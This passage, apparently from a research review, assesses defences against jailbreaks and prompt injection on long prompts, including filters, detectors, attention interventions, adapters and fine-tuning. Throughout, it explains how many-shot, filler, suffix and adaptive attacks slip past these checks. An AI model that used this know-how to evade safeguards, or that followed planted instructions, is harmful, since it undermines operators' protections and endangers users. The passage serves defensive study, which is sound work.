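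The figures do not even show which attack raises compliance more above a model's no-attack rate. Mistral fulfilled 58% of the haystack study's requests with no attack, almost the same as the headline rate for Llama. Ranking the two attacks would require running both on the same models and requests, with the same judge and the same number of queries to the target. Even then, the ranking might differ between models, as it did for many-shot jailbreaking.

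For others to compare its results, a report of an attack needs to state:

- the exact model and settings, including the system instructions, the randomness of the output and any reasoning effort, and what access the attacker had;
- how many requests the researchers used, how they chose them, and how often the goal was met without an attack;
- what counts as a success, and the judge's precision and recall on human-labelled responses from the same models and attacks;
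- the number of attempts per request, including any used to revise the prompt, and the rate for plain requests repeated equally often;
- the uncertainty of each rate, ideally with results for every request so that others can make paired comparisons;
- the cost of preparing the attack as well as running it.

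## How well do filters, detectors and added safety text work on long prompts?

An operator can inspect a prompt before the model reads it, then block it, remove part of it or add text to it. These defences leave the model unchanged, so they also work with commercial models whose weights the operator cannot access. Researchers have mostly tested them on short prompts, and several work much worse on long ones.

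### Filters for unusual or harmful text

A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds improbable. The perplexity of a prompt with $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token. Ordinary prose has a low perplexity and gibberish a high one, so the filter is best suited to unreadable adversarial suffixes. But perplexity depends on an average, and a long prompt can hide a suffix in it. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average negative log-probability of 3 and the 20 tokens of a suffix have an average of 10. Adding the suffix to a 50-token request raises the perplexity from about 20 to 148. Adding it to a 10,000-token document raises the perplexity only from 20.1 to 20.4.

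The filter could score short stretches of the prompt separately, which would expose the suffix again, but an attacker can respond by using readable text. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Context Injection* that AutoDAN's readable jailbreaks avoid simple perplexity-based detection. Many-shot prompts are also fluent. When Chen and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking fell only from 63.5% to 56.5%.

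A content filter looks for harmful subject matter. Many-shot prompts are easy for it to detect because they contain harmful answers from start to finish. Harmless filler is harder to catch this way. In an attack like Shah and colleagues' haystack, the only harmful text is the request, which may be one sentence among thousands of tokens. Xu and colleagues argue that long prompts dilute the local cues that simple filters depend on, much as they dilute attention. If the application keeps the user's request separate from the documents, the filter can check the request alone, but this does not help when one user writes the whole message.

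The best-known result against many-shot jailbreaking comes from Anthropic's 2024 post about the attack. Anil and colleagues describe a technique that classifies and modifies the prompt before the model receives it, which in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The post gives no details of the modification and no error rate on harmless prompts, and the models of that time are long out of date.

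A filter could also look for the repeated speaker labels of a fake dialogue, but one that checks only for the standard labels would miss many-shot jailbreaks that use others. Anil and colleagues found that using other labels made the attack more effective, if anything. Ackerman and Panickssery found that sanitising the input gave an incremental benefit against many-shot jailbreaking.

### Detectors for planted instructions

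A planted instruction may contain nothing harmful, so a detector has to recognise that it is an instruction and that it doesn't belong where it appears. Trained classifiers learn this from labelled examples. Some classify the text itself, some classify a single vector that summarises it, and PIShield uses a language model's internal features.

In a known-answer check, the operator gives a separate model a secret word to repeat, followed by the suspect text. If the word is missing from the output, something in the text has probably diverted the model. In principle, this can catch an instruction with unfamiliar wording, as long as the instruction stops the model from repeating the word. DataSentinel is a version of this check that uses a specially trained model.

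Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on LongPIBench, using planted text with a false claim of authority. For eight of them, this table gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate on the synthetic documents:

| Detector | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
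| Single-vector classifier | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Known-answer check | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| DataSentinel | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% | 77% / 14% | 54% / 0% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% / 62% | 0% / 42% | 1% / 98% | 0% / 37% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% / 0% | 41% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 73% / 5% |
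| PIShield | 0% / 34% | 0% / 45% | 0% / 85% | 0% / 13% |

The first four are useless here because they give every document the same verdict. The ninth, Attention Tracker, uses attention weights and was less extreme, but it still flagged 23% to 43% of harmless documents. The known-answer check probably fails because the model has to retain a secret word across thousands of tokens, and it may fail to do so even when the document is harmless. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

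PIShield did best, but it missed too many attacks for an operator to depend on it. It flagged none of the 400 harmless documents and caught 87% of the attacks on code review, but only 15% of those on email. On the real documents, it again had no false positives but missed 18% to 74% of attacks, depending on the task.

False positives matter because most documents are harmless. Suppose one résumé in 100 contains a planted instruction. Out of 10,000 résumés, Prompt Guard 2 would flag all 100 with planted instructions and about 4,060 harmless ones, so only 2.4% of its flags would be correct.

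The table gives only one pair of error rates for each detector, but if a detector outputs a score, changing its threshold reduces one error and increases the other. A detector that flags everything at its default threshold might still give hostile documents higher scores than harmless ones. Liu and colleagues also used only one attack in these tests. A classifier trained on blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions might miss a plausible message from conference organisers at any length.

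Error rates on attacks also don't measure whether the model can still do the user's task. *MINE* includes a comparison with INDIRECT-PIA, a trained detector that removes the instructions it finds. With this detector, none of the five standard attacks succeeded on any of three models, on either short or long documents. But when the planted text changed the topic gradually, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered only 20% of the users' questions about long documents correctly, compared with 82% to 87% under the other attacks. The detector had apparently removed the answers along with the attack.

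### What happens when a detector reads one segment at a time?

If a detector works on short text, an obvious fix is to split a long document into short segments and flag the document if any segment is flagged. This should help against filler, since the harmful request would fill a large part of its own segment. The trouble is that every extra segment is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless documents with $m$ segments that it flags is

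$$1-(1-f)^m$$

If the detector flags 2% of harmless segments ($f$ = 2%), it flags 18% of harmless documents with 10 segments, 64% of those with 50, and 98% of those with 200. To flag only 2% of harmless 50-segment documents, it could flag only about one harmless segment in 2,500. Checking that it meets this standard would require testing it on many thousands of harmless segments.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a detector may raise several false alarms on one email thread because it is full of harmless requests to colleagues, and none on another. This would make the false-alarm rate per document lower than the formula gives, though still at least 2% if each segment has a 2% chance of a false alarm.

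Liu and colleagues tried several segment sizes. With smaller segments, detectors missed fewer attacks but produced far more false positives, and no detector reached a good balance at any size. Splitting also does little against an attacker who spreads an instruction over several places, as in *Divide and Inject*, because each segment may look harmless by itself.

### Delimiters, reminders and repeated instructions

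Another approach leaves the hostile text in the prompt and helps the model ignore it. Delimiters mark where the untrusted document begins and ends. A reminder tells the model not to follow instructions in the document. The "sandwich" defence repeats the user's instruction after the document, so that the document no longer comes last in the prompt.

These methods all depend on the model following the operator's text over the attacker's. Delimiters and reminders could in principle weaken any planted instruction, but they don't help when the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. Delimiters can also fail because, as Ye and colleagues found, wording alone can make a model treat text as coming from a particular role.

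The *MINE* experiments tested these defences on the benchmark's 694 short question-answering passages and their expanded versions. The researchers generated the expansions without repeating the answer, and the planted text asked for something unrelated to the question. The table shows the average success rate of five attacks on short passages and then on long ones:

| Added text | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
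|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
| Warning about malicious content | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
| Delimiters | 74% → 62% | 57% → 58% | 61% → 52% |
| Repeated instruction | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |

On Llama-3.1-70B, the reminder prevented many attacks on short passages but none on long ones, where attacks succeeded slightly more often than with no defence. The researchers attribute this to the longer text diluting the reminder. Results from the other two models neither support nor refute this explanation, because even on short passages the reminder had no effect on Llama-3.2-3B and only a small one on Qwen. However, the warning protected Qwen about as well on long passages as on short ones, so added safety text does not always become less effective as passages get longer.

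The repeated instruction remained effective on all three models. Unlike the reminder, which comes before the document, it comes after, so a longer document doesn't move it further from the answer. This fits the earlier evidence that text close to the answer has more influence.

Repeating the instruction did almost nothing in LongPIBench, where attacks still succeeded in at least 92% of cases on every task. The attackers' goals may explain the difference from the question-answering experiment. There, a model can't both write an advertisement and answer only the user's question, so repeating the question exposes the conflict. But a paper reviewer wants a rating and the planted paragraph supplies one, so repeating the request for a rating doesn't tell the model to ignore that paragraph.

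### How much of the failure is due to length?

According to Liu and colleagues, tests on short prompts make current defences look much better than they are. The evidence comes from three defences. SecInfer spends extra computation when the model answers. PromptLocate uses DataSentinel to detect an attack, then locates and removes the planted text before the model reads the document. MetaSecAlign 8B is a fine-tuned Llama model. All three reduced attack success to between 0% and 1% on three short benchmarks. On LongPIBench, attacks succeeded on average 91% of the time against SecInfer, 45% against PromptLocate and 78% against MetaSecAlign 8B.

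The benchmarks in this comparison differ not only in length but also in their tasks and probably their attacks. Liu and colleagues say they used the same "combined" attack everywhere, a mixture of older handwritten tricks, but the LongPIBench averages exactly match the averages of their results for the false-authority attack. Without a defence, the false-authority attack has an average success rate of 98%, while the combined attack averages 65% on Llama-3.1-8B and 90% on Qwen3-8B. It is also unclear which model was tested, because the undefended success rates listed beside the defences are those of Qwen3-8B, not the Llama model named.

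A better test of length uses the same paper, system prompt, attack and model each time, and varies only how much of the paper the model receives. Its success rates are in the middle three columns below. The first column gives the rates on one of the short benchmarks, and the last gives the paper-review rates from the main defence results:

| Defence | Short benchmark | Abstract only | Abstract and two sections | Full paper | Full paper, main results |
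|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 92% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Warning | 59% | 93% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Delimiters | 63% | 91% | 91% | 96% | 100% |
| Repeated instruction | 61% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 100% |
| SecInfer | 0% | 92% | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| PromptLocate | 0% | 13% | 19% | 45% | 56% |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 78% | 100% |

SecInfer stopped every attack on the short benchmark but almost none on an abstract, which is also short, so its failure came from something about the task or the attack and had little to do with length. Warnings, delimiters and repeated instructions had also already failed on the abstract, so length had little to do with their failure either. Only PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign 8B became clearly worse as the paper got longer.

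The size of that decline is uncertain because Liu and colleagues probably copied the wrong row into the "full paper" column. All seven rates there are identical to the averages over LongPIBench's four tasks, although this test used only paper review. The natural replacement would be the main results for paper review, which make the decline steeper. Adding two sections made hardly any difference, so the evidence for a length effect comes almost entirely from the full paper.

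Liu and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The added text may dilute whatever signal the defence relies on, and it may also change the relative positions of the trusted and planted instructions. Their results can't show which matters more.

The detector DataSentinel caught every attack on the synthetic papers, yet more than half of the attacks still succeeded after PromptLocate ran. The failure must therefore come in locating or removing the planted text. The planted paragraph includes several sentences of praise as well as the command, so removing only part of it might leave enough to influence the rating.

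DataSentinel also flagged every harmless paper, so PromptLocate would search all of them for text to remove. Liu and colleagues do not report how much legitimate text PromptLocate removed or whether the reviews got worse. With PromptLocate in place, the attack succeeded 87% of the time on real papers and 23% of the time on real email threads.

### Keeping only the relevant text

The MINE defence keeps the parts of a document that are relevant to the user's question and discards the rest, in the hope of removing the planted instruction. Because it does not try to recognise attacks, it could remove an instruction that no detector has been trained on, provided the instruction is off topic.

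The method splits the document into spans of one or more sentences and represents each span, and the question, as a vector of length 1. For a set of spans, it calculates

$$-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-s^2)-\alpha V$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the spans, $V$ measures how widely the spans are scattered around that average, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for scatter. The first term rewards relevance. It is 0.14 when $s$ is 0.5 and 0.51 when $s$ is 0.8. The second term penalises spans that have little to do with the others, as a planted instruction often would. The researchers call the first term mutual information, but it depends only on the similarity, so in practice it is a relevance score.

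Trying every possible set of spans would take too long, so MINE gives each span a weight, adjusts all the weights together in 20 small steps to raise the score, and keeps the spans with the highest weights. It keeps five spans for short passages and 40 for long ones. It puts the most relevant span first because models tend to overlook text in the middle.

The scatter penalty, with $\alpha$ at 0.4, cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.2-3B with short passages from 12% to 0.5%. On long passages, the average success rate was at most 1.6% on each of the three models, and *MINE* reports average accuracy between 81% and 89%. No other defence in the comparison had both such low attack success and such high accuracy.

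These results are for attacks designed without MINE in mind. An adaptive attacker who knows the algorithm and its settings can disguise the instruction as text on the document's topic and place it at both ends. In tests on Llama-3.1-70B, this attack succeeded in 4.8% of cases on short passages and 23.2% on long ones, where accuracy fell to 65%. The standard attacks succeeded only 0.4% of the time on long passages. The adaptive attack probably works better on long passages because MINE keeps eight times as many spans from them, so a disguised instruction has more places to fill.

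On long passages, the same attack succeeded in 40% of cases with the repeated instruction and 98% with the reminder. The paper calls MINE the only usable defence against an adaptive attacker. The researchers designed part of the attack to get past MINE, so the other defences might do even worse against attacks designed for them.

The question-answering task also suits this method unusually well. The researchers built the long passages around a sentence that answers the question on its own, so MINE can discard most of the text without losing anything important. Reviewing a paper or summarising a correspondence requires most of the document. A planted sentence about the paper's rating would also be highly relevant to a user who has asked for a rating. MINE has not been tested on such tasks, and its accuracy on long passages without an attack is not reported. On short passages without an attack,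 it lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

### Safety examples after the request

A many-shot prompt uses examples of compliance to get a model to comply, so a defender can try to counter it with an example of refusal. SafeEnd, which Chen and colleagues published in May 2026, follows the user's request with one exchange in which an assistant refuses a harmful question. The exchange is the same for every prompt and model.

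Against many-shot jailbreaking on HarmBench requests, the defense reduced the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attack seldom worked on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro even without the defense, so the reductions were smaller, from 10.2% to 4.5% and from 10.5% to 4.2% respectively. The success rate stayed low as the number of harmful examples rose from 32 to 256. For two attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns, the success rate fell to 0% on all four models.

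The extra exchange caused few unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the share refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 19.3% to 19.7% on Qwen. On OKTest, another set of harmless questions, it rose from 8.0% to 8.4% on Llama and from 1.6% to 3.2% on Qwen. Scores on two long-context benchmarks fell by at most 0.7 points. The defence added about 0.05 seconds per answer on Llama.

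On Llama, the exchange worked best at the end of the prompt, where many-shot jailbreaking succeeded in 4.2% of cases, compared with 42.5% when the exchange was among the harmful examples and 58.0% when it was at the start. Chen and colleagues explain this with their theory that harmful examples act like fine-tuning. In their account, the refusal pulls the model's representation of the request back to the region where the model refuses.

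Chen and colleagues' explanation can't be right, because the exchange comes after the request and, like filler placed there, cannot change how the model represents the request. Its effect must arise at later positions, in the exchange itself and in the tokens just before the answer, which can draw on both the request and the refusal. An exchange at the start or in the middle could change the representation of the request, yet those positions worked far less well. The placement test therefore also counts against the explanation, even though it supports their choice of position. A simpler explanation is that the model has just read a refusal and continues in the same way.

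The tests do not cover the hardest cases. The prompts listed for SafeEnd are short, with averages of about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens. Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the added exchange and writes the prompt to counteract it, though they acknowledge that tests with more adaptive adversaries are needed. Because every prompt gets the same exchange, an attacker who knew its wording could easily prepare for it.

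Other defences choose their safety text to fit the prompt. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that searches a database for safety examples that match the attack. Four examples cut the average success rate of simulated real-world jailbreaks to below 10% on Llama-3.1, Qwen and Mistral models. For two of the attacks, the system almost always retrieved the right type of example once the database held 8 to 16 of them. In the SafeEnd tests, a defence with ten general safety examples reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama only from 63.5% to 55.0%. Matching the examples to the attack might explain this difference, but the two studies also used different attacks.

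Xu and colleagues have a separate model write a short risk report about each prompt, which the protected model reads before the prompt. A fast version classifies the prompt in one pass. A slower version, meant for prompts whose harmful intent is disguised or scattered over a long text, uses an agent that gathers evidence in several steps. Both reduced attack success in their tests, and the slower one did better on those prompts. But the report goes at the front, where the reminder lost its effect on Llama-3.1-70B and the refusal example had little effect. Moving the report to the end would be easy to test.

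## Can changes to attention or further training make the model itself resistant?

Filters, detectors and added safety text leave the model unchanged. Developers, and operators who run open-weight models, can also read the model's attention weights, change them while it processes a prompt, alter its internal state, or train it further. These defences take up no space in the prompt, so a long document can't push them further from the answer. But several of them depend on attention weights, which also change with prompt length.

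### Reading attention to detect planted instructions

Attention Tracker, a detector from 2025, relies on attention heads that behave differently when a planted instruction succeeds. On a harmless prompt, these heads attend mainly to the original instruction, and during an attack they shift to the planted text. The detector selects the heads in advance by comparing prompts with and without an attack. For a new prompt, it calculates

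$$S=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{(h)}$$

where $H$ is the set of selected heads, $I$ is the set of tokens in the original instruction, and $\alpha_i^{(h)}$ is the attention weight that the prompt's last token gives to token $i$ in head $h$. If $S$ is below a threshold, the detector flags the prompt.

On the long documents in LongPIBench, Attention Tracker flagged 23% to 43% of harmless documents, depending on the task, and missed 0% to 21% of attacks. This is a better balance between false alarms and missed attacks than most of the other detectors had, but most of its flags would still be false alarms where attacks are rare.

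Dilution may explain the false alarms, although LongPIBench did not test this. Suppose the original instruction gets 60% of a head's attention and a 500-token document gets the rest. If the document is ten times as long and its tokens have similar scores, the instruction's share falls to 13% without any attack. A threshold that works on short documents could then flag almost every long one. An operator could set a different threshold for each length, but harmless documents of the same length also differ in how much attention they attract.

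Li and colleagues tried a similar detector against their altered images, which draw attention away from the start of the prompt. The detector divides the attention on the start of the prompt by the attention on the image and flags ratios below 0.15. It caught few of the attacks because the ratio often stayed within the normal range. This is surprising, since they also report that the attack cut attention to the start of the prompt by about 80%. One possible reason is that the detector averages over all layers and heads, which could hide a large change in the last few layers, the attack's main target.

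### Restoring attention to the start of the prompt

Li and colleagues also tried to reverse the shift in attention. Their defence, called attention steering, adds a fixed amount $b$ to the attention scores of the tokens at the start of the prompt. If those tokens had weight $w$ in a head, their new weight is

$$w'=\frac{we^{b}}{1-w+we^{b}}$$

For example, if an attack has reduced their weight to 6%, a $b$ of 0.5 raises it to about 10%, a $b$ of 1 to 15%, and a $b$ of 2 to 32%.

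On 50 harmful requests to Qwen-VL, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases without steering, 76% with $b$ at 0.5, 84% with $b$ at 1, and 26% with $b$ at 2. Li and colleagues treat the rise from 76% to 84% as a real effect, but it is a difference of four requests, well within sampling noise. The drop to 26% with $b$ at 2 is far too large to be noise.

However, the strongest setting also shortened the model's answers and had other side effects on its output that the paper does not describe in detail. An attack can fail because steering makes the model refuse or because it garbles the answer. Without results on harmless requests, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from refusals rather than garbled answers. This uncertainty also weakens the experiment as evidence that the loss of attention causes the jailbreak.

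A fixed $b$ would also become less effective as prompts get longer. Under the simple dilution arithmetic, a $b$ of 2 offsets roughly a sevenfold increase in competing tokens. A prompt 100 times as long would need a $b$ of about 4.6, and the side effects might grow as $b$ increases.

### Weakening the strongest contributions

Ben-Tov and colleagues take the opposite approach with Hijacking Suppression, which weakens whatever dominates the template tokens just before the answer. The defence ranks all contributions from the user's text to those tokens, across every layer and head, by attention weight and multiplies each of the top 1% by 0.1. It requires no training and does not depend on locating the adversarial suffix.

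They tested it on about 1,500 prompts that combined harmful requests with ready-made GCG suffixes. They also measured the quality of the model's answers to ordinary requests (AlpacaEval) and its general knowledge (MMLU):

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in AlpacaEval | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 9.3% | −2.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% | −1.0 points | −0.7 points |
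| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% | −1.6 points | −0.6 points |

These reductions are large, and the measured loss of performance is small. The paper's text puts the reductions at 2.5-fold to tenfold, but the largest in its table is about 6.4-fold. Neither benchmark is designed to measure over-refusal, so the defence may make the model refuse more harmless requests without affecting the scores. The wording of ordinary answers also changed noticeably. On a measure of overlap where identical texts score 1, answers with and without the defence averaged 0.55 to 0.70, which Ben-Tov and colleagues consider highly similar.

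The 1% rule could behave quite differently on a long prompt. One percent of the contributions is half a token per head and layer in a 50-token request, but 100 tokens in a 10,000-token document. Attention usually concentrates on a few tokens, so those 100 could include most of what the model needs, including the user's question. A smaller percentage might avoid this, but the main experiments did not vary prompt length.

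The attacker in these experiments also didn't know about the defence. An attacker with the model's weights could run the suffix search with the suppression switched on and look for text whose influence does not depend on a few very high attention weights. Other attacks may not depend on high attention weights anyway. The hand-written jailbreaks that Ben-Tov and colleagues examined were less dominant than GCG suffixes, and an attack that gradually changes the meaning of a word does not obviously need a dominant string.

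### Rescaling whole attention heads

Hijacking Suppression applies the same rule to every model. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, instead learn which heads to change and by how much. The model's own weights stay fixed. For each selected head, the defence multiplies the head's entire output at a token by a positive number

$$\alpha=\exp\left[\lambda\,g\left(\frac{\tilde{q}^{T}w}{\sqrt{d}}+b\right)\right]$$

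where $\tilde{q}$ is the head's query at that token, scaled to a standard size, $d$ is the query's length, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. The function $g$ is nonlinear, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the changes can be. The head's output becomes weaker if $\alpha$ is below 1 and stronger if it is above 1. Because $\alpha$ depends on the query, the same head can be strong in one prompt and weak in another.

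The defence acts only while the model reads the prompt. It still affects the answer, because the model generates each new token using the keys and values it stored for the prompt.

Training has three stages. The researchers first learn the multipliers for all heads, then search for the best 20% of heads while still adjusting the multipliers, and finally refine the multipliers for the chosen heads. The training examples pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with the model's usual answers. As few as 30 examples were enough to get the results below.

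Obidov and colleagues tested the defence on nine types of fixed attack, including plain harmful requests, with 235 prompts of each type. They also ran two adaptive attacks. In one, GCG searched for suffixes on the defended model. In the other, PAIR revised its prompts using the defended model's answers. The table shows the share of attacks that each model rejected, without and then with the defence:

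| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive GCG | Adaptive PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5% → 99.6% | 90.6% → 98.3% | 71.5% → 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.7% → 92.1% | 58.3% → 71.5% | 37.9% → 72.3% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 43.2% → 91.6% | 35.3% → 87.7% | 30.2% → 75.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77.8% → 99.8% | 71.9% → 90.2% | 47.2% → 92.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.8% → 99.9% | 91.5% → 97.0% | 57.9% → 89.4% |

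On average, the defence raised the rejection rate from 71% to 97% for fixed attacks and from 59% to 85% for adaptive ones. The gain is about 26 points in both cases, but the defence stopped 88% of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and only 64% of the adaptive ones.

Llama-3.1-8B rejected 99.6% of the fixed attacks with the defense, but it already rejected 87.5% without it. Against adaptive PAIR, its rejection rate rose by less than 7 points, which is within sampling noise for 235 prompts.

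The defence was also trained on different data for the two kinds of test. For the fixed attacks, the training examples included human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts, while for the adaptive attacks they included only plain harmful requests. Some of the difference between 97% and 85% could therefore come from the training data rather than the attacker's ability to adapt.

The adaptive GCG attack was also rather weak. It succeeded on only 28% of requests to Vicuna-13B with no defence, whereas Zou and colleagues reported 99 successes out of 100 on another Vicuna model. The two tests used different requests and judges, but a determined attacker could probably do considerably better than the table suggests.

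The extra protection made Llama more cautious. It refused 13.2% of harmless prompts that look harmful, up from 7.6%, and accepted 98.0% of ordinary requests, down from 99.4%. With the 30-example version, the other four models' refusal rates for harmless prompts that look harmful changed by less than 2 percentage points. General knowledge scores hardly changed on average.

### Which part of AttentionSwitch does the work?

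Comparisons by Obidov and colleagues suggest that their method benefits more from making the multiplier depend on the query than from choosing the heads and multipliers together, which is the feature they emphasise. With both features, the average rejection rate was 96.6%. Choosing the heads first and the multipliers afterwards lowered it to 92.7%, while using a fixed multiplier for each head lowered it to 82.9%. A fixed multiplier is the same for harmful and harmless requests, so its value has to be a compromise between them.

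The number of heads changed also mattered. Averaged over three sizes of training set, the rejection rate was 81.7% when 1% of heads were changed and 98.1% when 20% were. Changing well over 30% generally made the defence worse. Yin and colleagues found that suppressing eight heads was enough to stop two models from refusing. Breaking a refusal may therefore take changes to far fewer heads than protecting it does, though the two studies used different models and methods.

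Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples produced models that rejected almost as many attacks (96.1% on average), but mainly because they rejected most requests of any kind. They accepted only 25% of ordinary requests, and in four of the five models, general knowledge fell to about the level of random guessing. This is a good reason to distrust any defence reported without its over-refusal rate, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning with more data and gentler settings.

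### Adding a signal at every token

A safety instruction in the prompt has to compete for attention with everything else in it. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, avoid this competition by changing the model's weights or internal state slightly at every token. One version is a low-rank adapter, a small set of numbers that modifies larger weight matrices. Another is a steering vector, a direction $v$ that the system adds to the internal state $h$:

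$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\max(0,\,w^{T}h+b)\,v$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned and determine how strongly the vector applies at each token, and the operator can adjust the overall strength $\alpha$. The formula has no sum over the other tokens, so a longer prompt does not directly dilute the added signal.

The training data contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. Lowet and Kurzeja used Claude Opus 5 to generate about 18,000 conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have. They generated a similar set from a handbook on careful work, which does not cover values. Then they trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second adapter from the first to cancel the effects of style and format.

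The researchers tested long prompts by putting up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses between the system instructions and a jailbreak. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, safety instructions worked well without the added text. Their benefit shrank as the text got longer, and eventually the model did worse with them than without them. The adapters and steering vectors kept their effect at every length tested.

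This is the clearest evidence for intervening inside the model on long prompts, but it is narrow. All the long prompts used one family of jailbreak templates, because padding changed the undefended model's response to the others too much for a useful comparison. The model is also unusual in that three-quarters of its layers use linear attention, which has no softmax, so dilution may affect it differently than it affects an ordinary transformer.

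The comparison also puts the safety instructions at the front, their worst position. Lowet and Kurzeja suspect instructions work better near the attack, which fits the finding in *MINE* that an instruction repeated after a long passage remained effective. Placing the safety instructions after the book would show whether the adapters outperform well-placed text or only text at the front.

A simpler steering vector, which pushes the model's state towards refusal, also held up on the long prompts, so the constitution is not necessary for resistance to added length. Its advantage was clearer in conversations where an attacker builds up to a harmful request over several turns. One such attack, Crescendo, succeeded 99% of the time on the undefended model. Most attacks still succeeded with each defense, but the low-rank adapters reduced the success rate by 16 to 34 points, depending on the random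 starting point of training, compared with 8 points for the refusal vector and 3 for the safety instructions.

The effect of the constitution-based steering vector varied even more between training runs. On the jailbreak used in the long-prompt test, without added text, it reduced attack success by 12 points in one run and 51 in another. The low-rank adapters were much more consistent on that jailbreak, reducing attack success by 54 to 56 points and almost eliminating the attack.

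At the default strength, the adapters and the constitution-based steering vectors increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, a larger side effect than AttentionSwitch had on Llama. They also lowered scores on coding and tool use. An operator could keep $\alpha$ low for most users and raise it after suspicious behaviour, but would need a reliable way to recognise that behaviour.

### Training against many-shot jailbreaks

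Developers can also train the model not to follow hostile examples. Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning increased the number of examples a many-shot attack needed but hardly changed how quickly additional examples strengthened it, so a long enough prompt could still succeed.

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to flatten the curve by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Many were many-shot prompts with roughly 8 to 65 examples, each ending in an appropriate answer instead of a harmful or insulting one. In these prompts, only the final answer counted toward the training loss, so the model learned to break the pattern rather than continue it. The rest were ordinary conversations and number sequences, included so the model would still learn from harmless examples.

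They combined this with input cleaning, which removes the standard markers for user and assistant turns from the user's text. An attacker then has to imitate a dialogue with made-up labels, so half of the many-shot training prompts used such labels to prepare the model.

The original model was highly vulnerable with 48 harmful examples. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the jailbreaks, and cleaning alone eliminated them on three of the four test datasets. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original, but no fewer harmful ones. This was a much better result than the 30-example fine-tuning achieved in the AttentionSwitch comparison.

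The slope also changed. On three of the four datasets, it became zero or slightly positive after fine-tuning, so more examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth, it remained negative. If $L$ is the average negative log-likelihood per token of the harmful answer and $n$ is the number of examples, the fitted line for that dataset is approximately

$$\log L=0.10-0.011\log_2 n$$

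Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks begin when $L$ falls to about 1, where $\log L$ is 0. Based on these rounded figures, reaching that point would take about nine doublings, or 550 examples. Given the uncertainty in the slope alone, the number could be anywhere from about 200 to 2,200. They themselves project around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens.

They say this is four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the projection could be tested directly.

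### Do the later results overturn the earlier finding?

Ackerman and Panickssery's results refute the strong claim that fine-tuning can only raise the curve. They show that training can also change its slope, at least on one small model and in prompts of up to 48 examples. The results don't refute the practical worry that a sufficiently long prompt will still work, and on one dataset the fitted line predicts that it will.

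A flat line on the other three datasets is encouraging, but it covers a short range. Anil and colleagues tested up to 256 examples and nearly 70,000 tokens, while the new model trained on at most 65 examples. It may have learned to treat a dialogue of that length as suspicious without learning how to handle one ten times longer. The two studies also used different models and training data, so a single improvement in method may not explain the difference in slope.

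Training against one form of the attack may also leave the model vulnerable to others. Kim and colleagues found that instruction training made Llama 3.1 more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. A fair test of the fine-tuned model would include harmless examples and filler as well as the harmful dialogues it learned to resist.

### Training on long documents

The *LongSafety* training set covers a wider range of long inputs, each paired with a safe answer. Some inputs combine harmless documents with a harmful or misleading question, some have harmful passages scattered through a long text, and others consist entirely of harmful material, such as a series of harmful dialogues.

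The researchers fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. All six became safer on a test set of about 1,000 long questions, which the researchers built alongside the training data, and their general ability did not decline.

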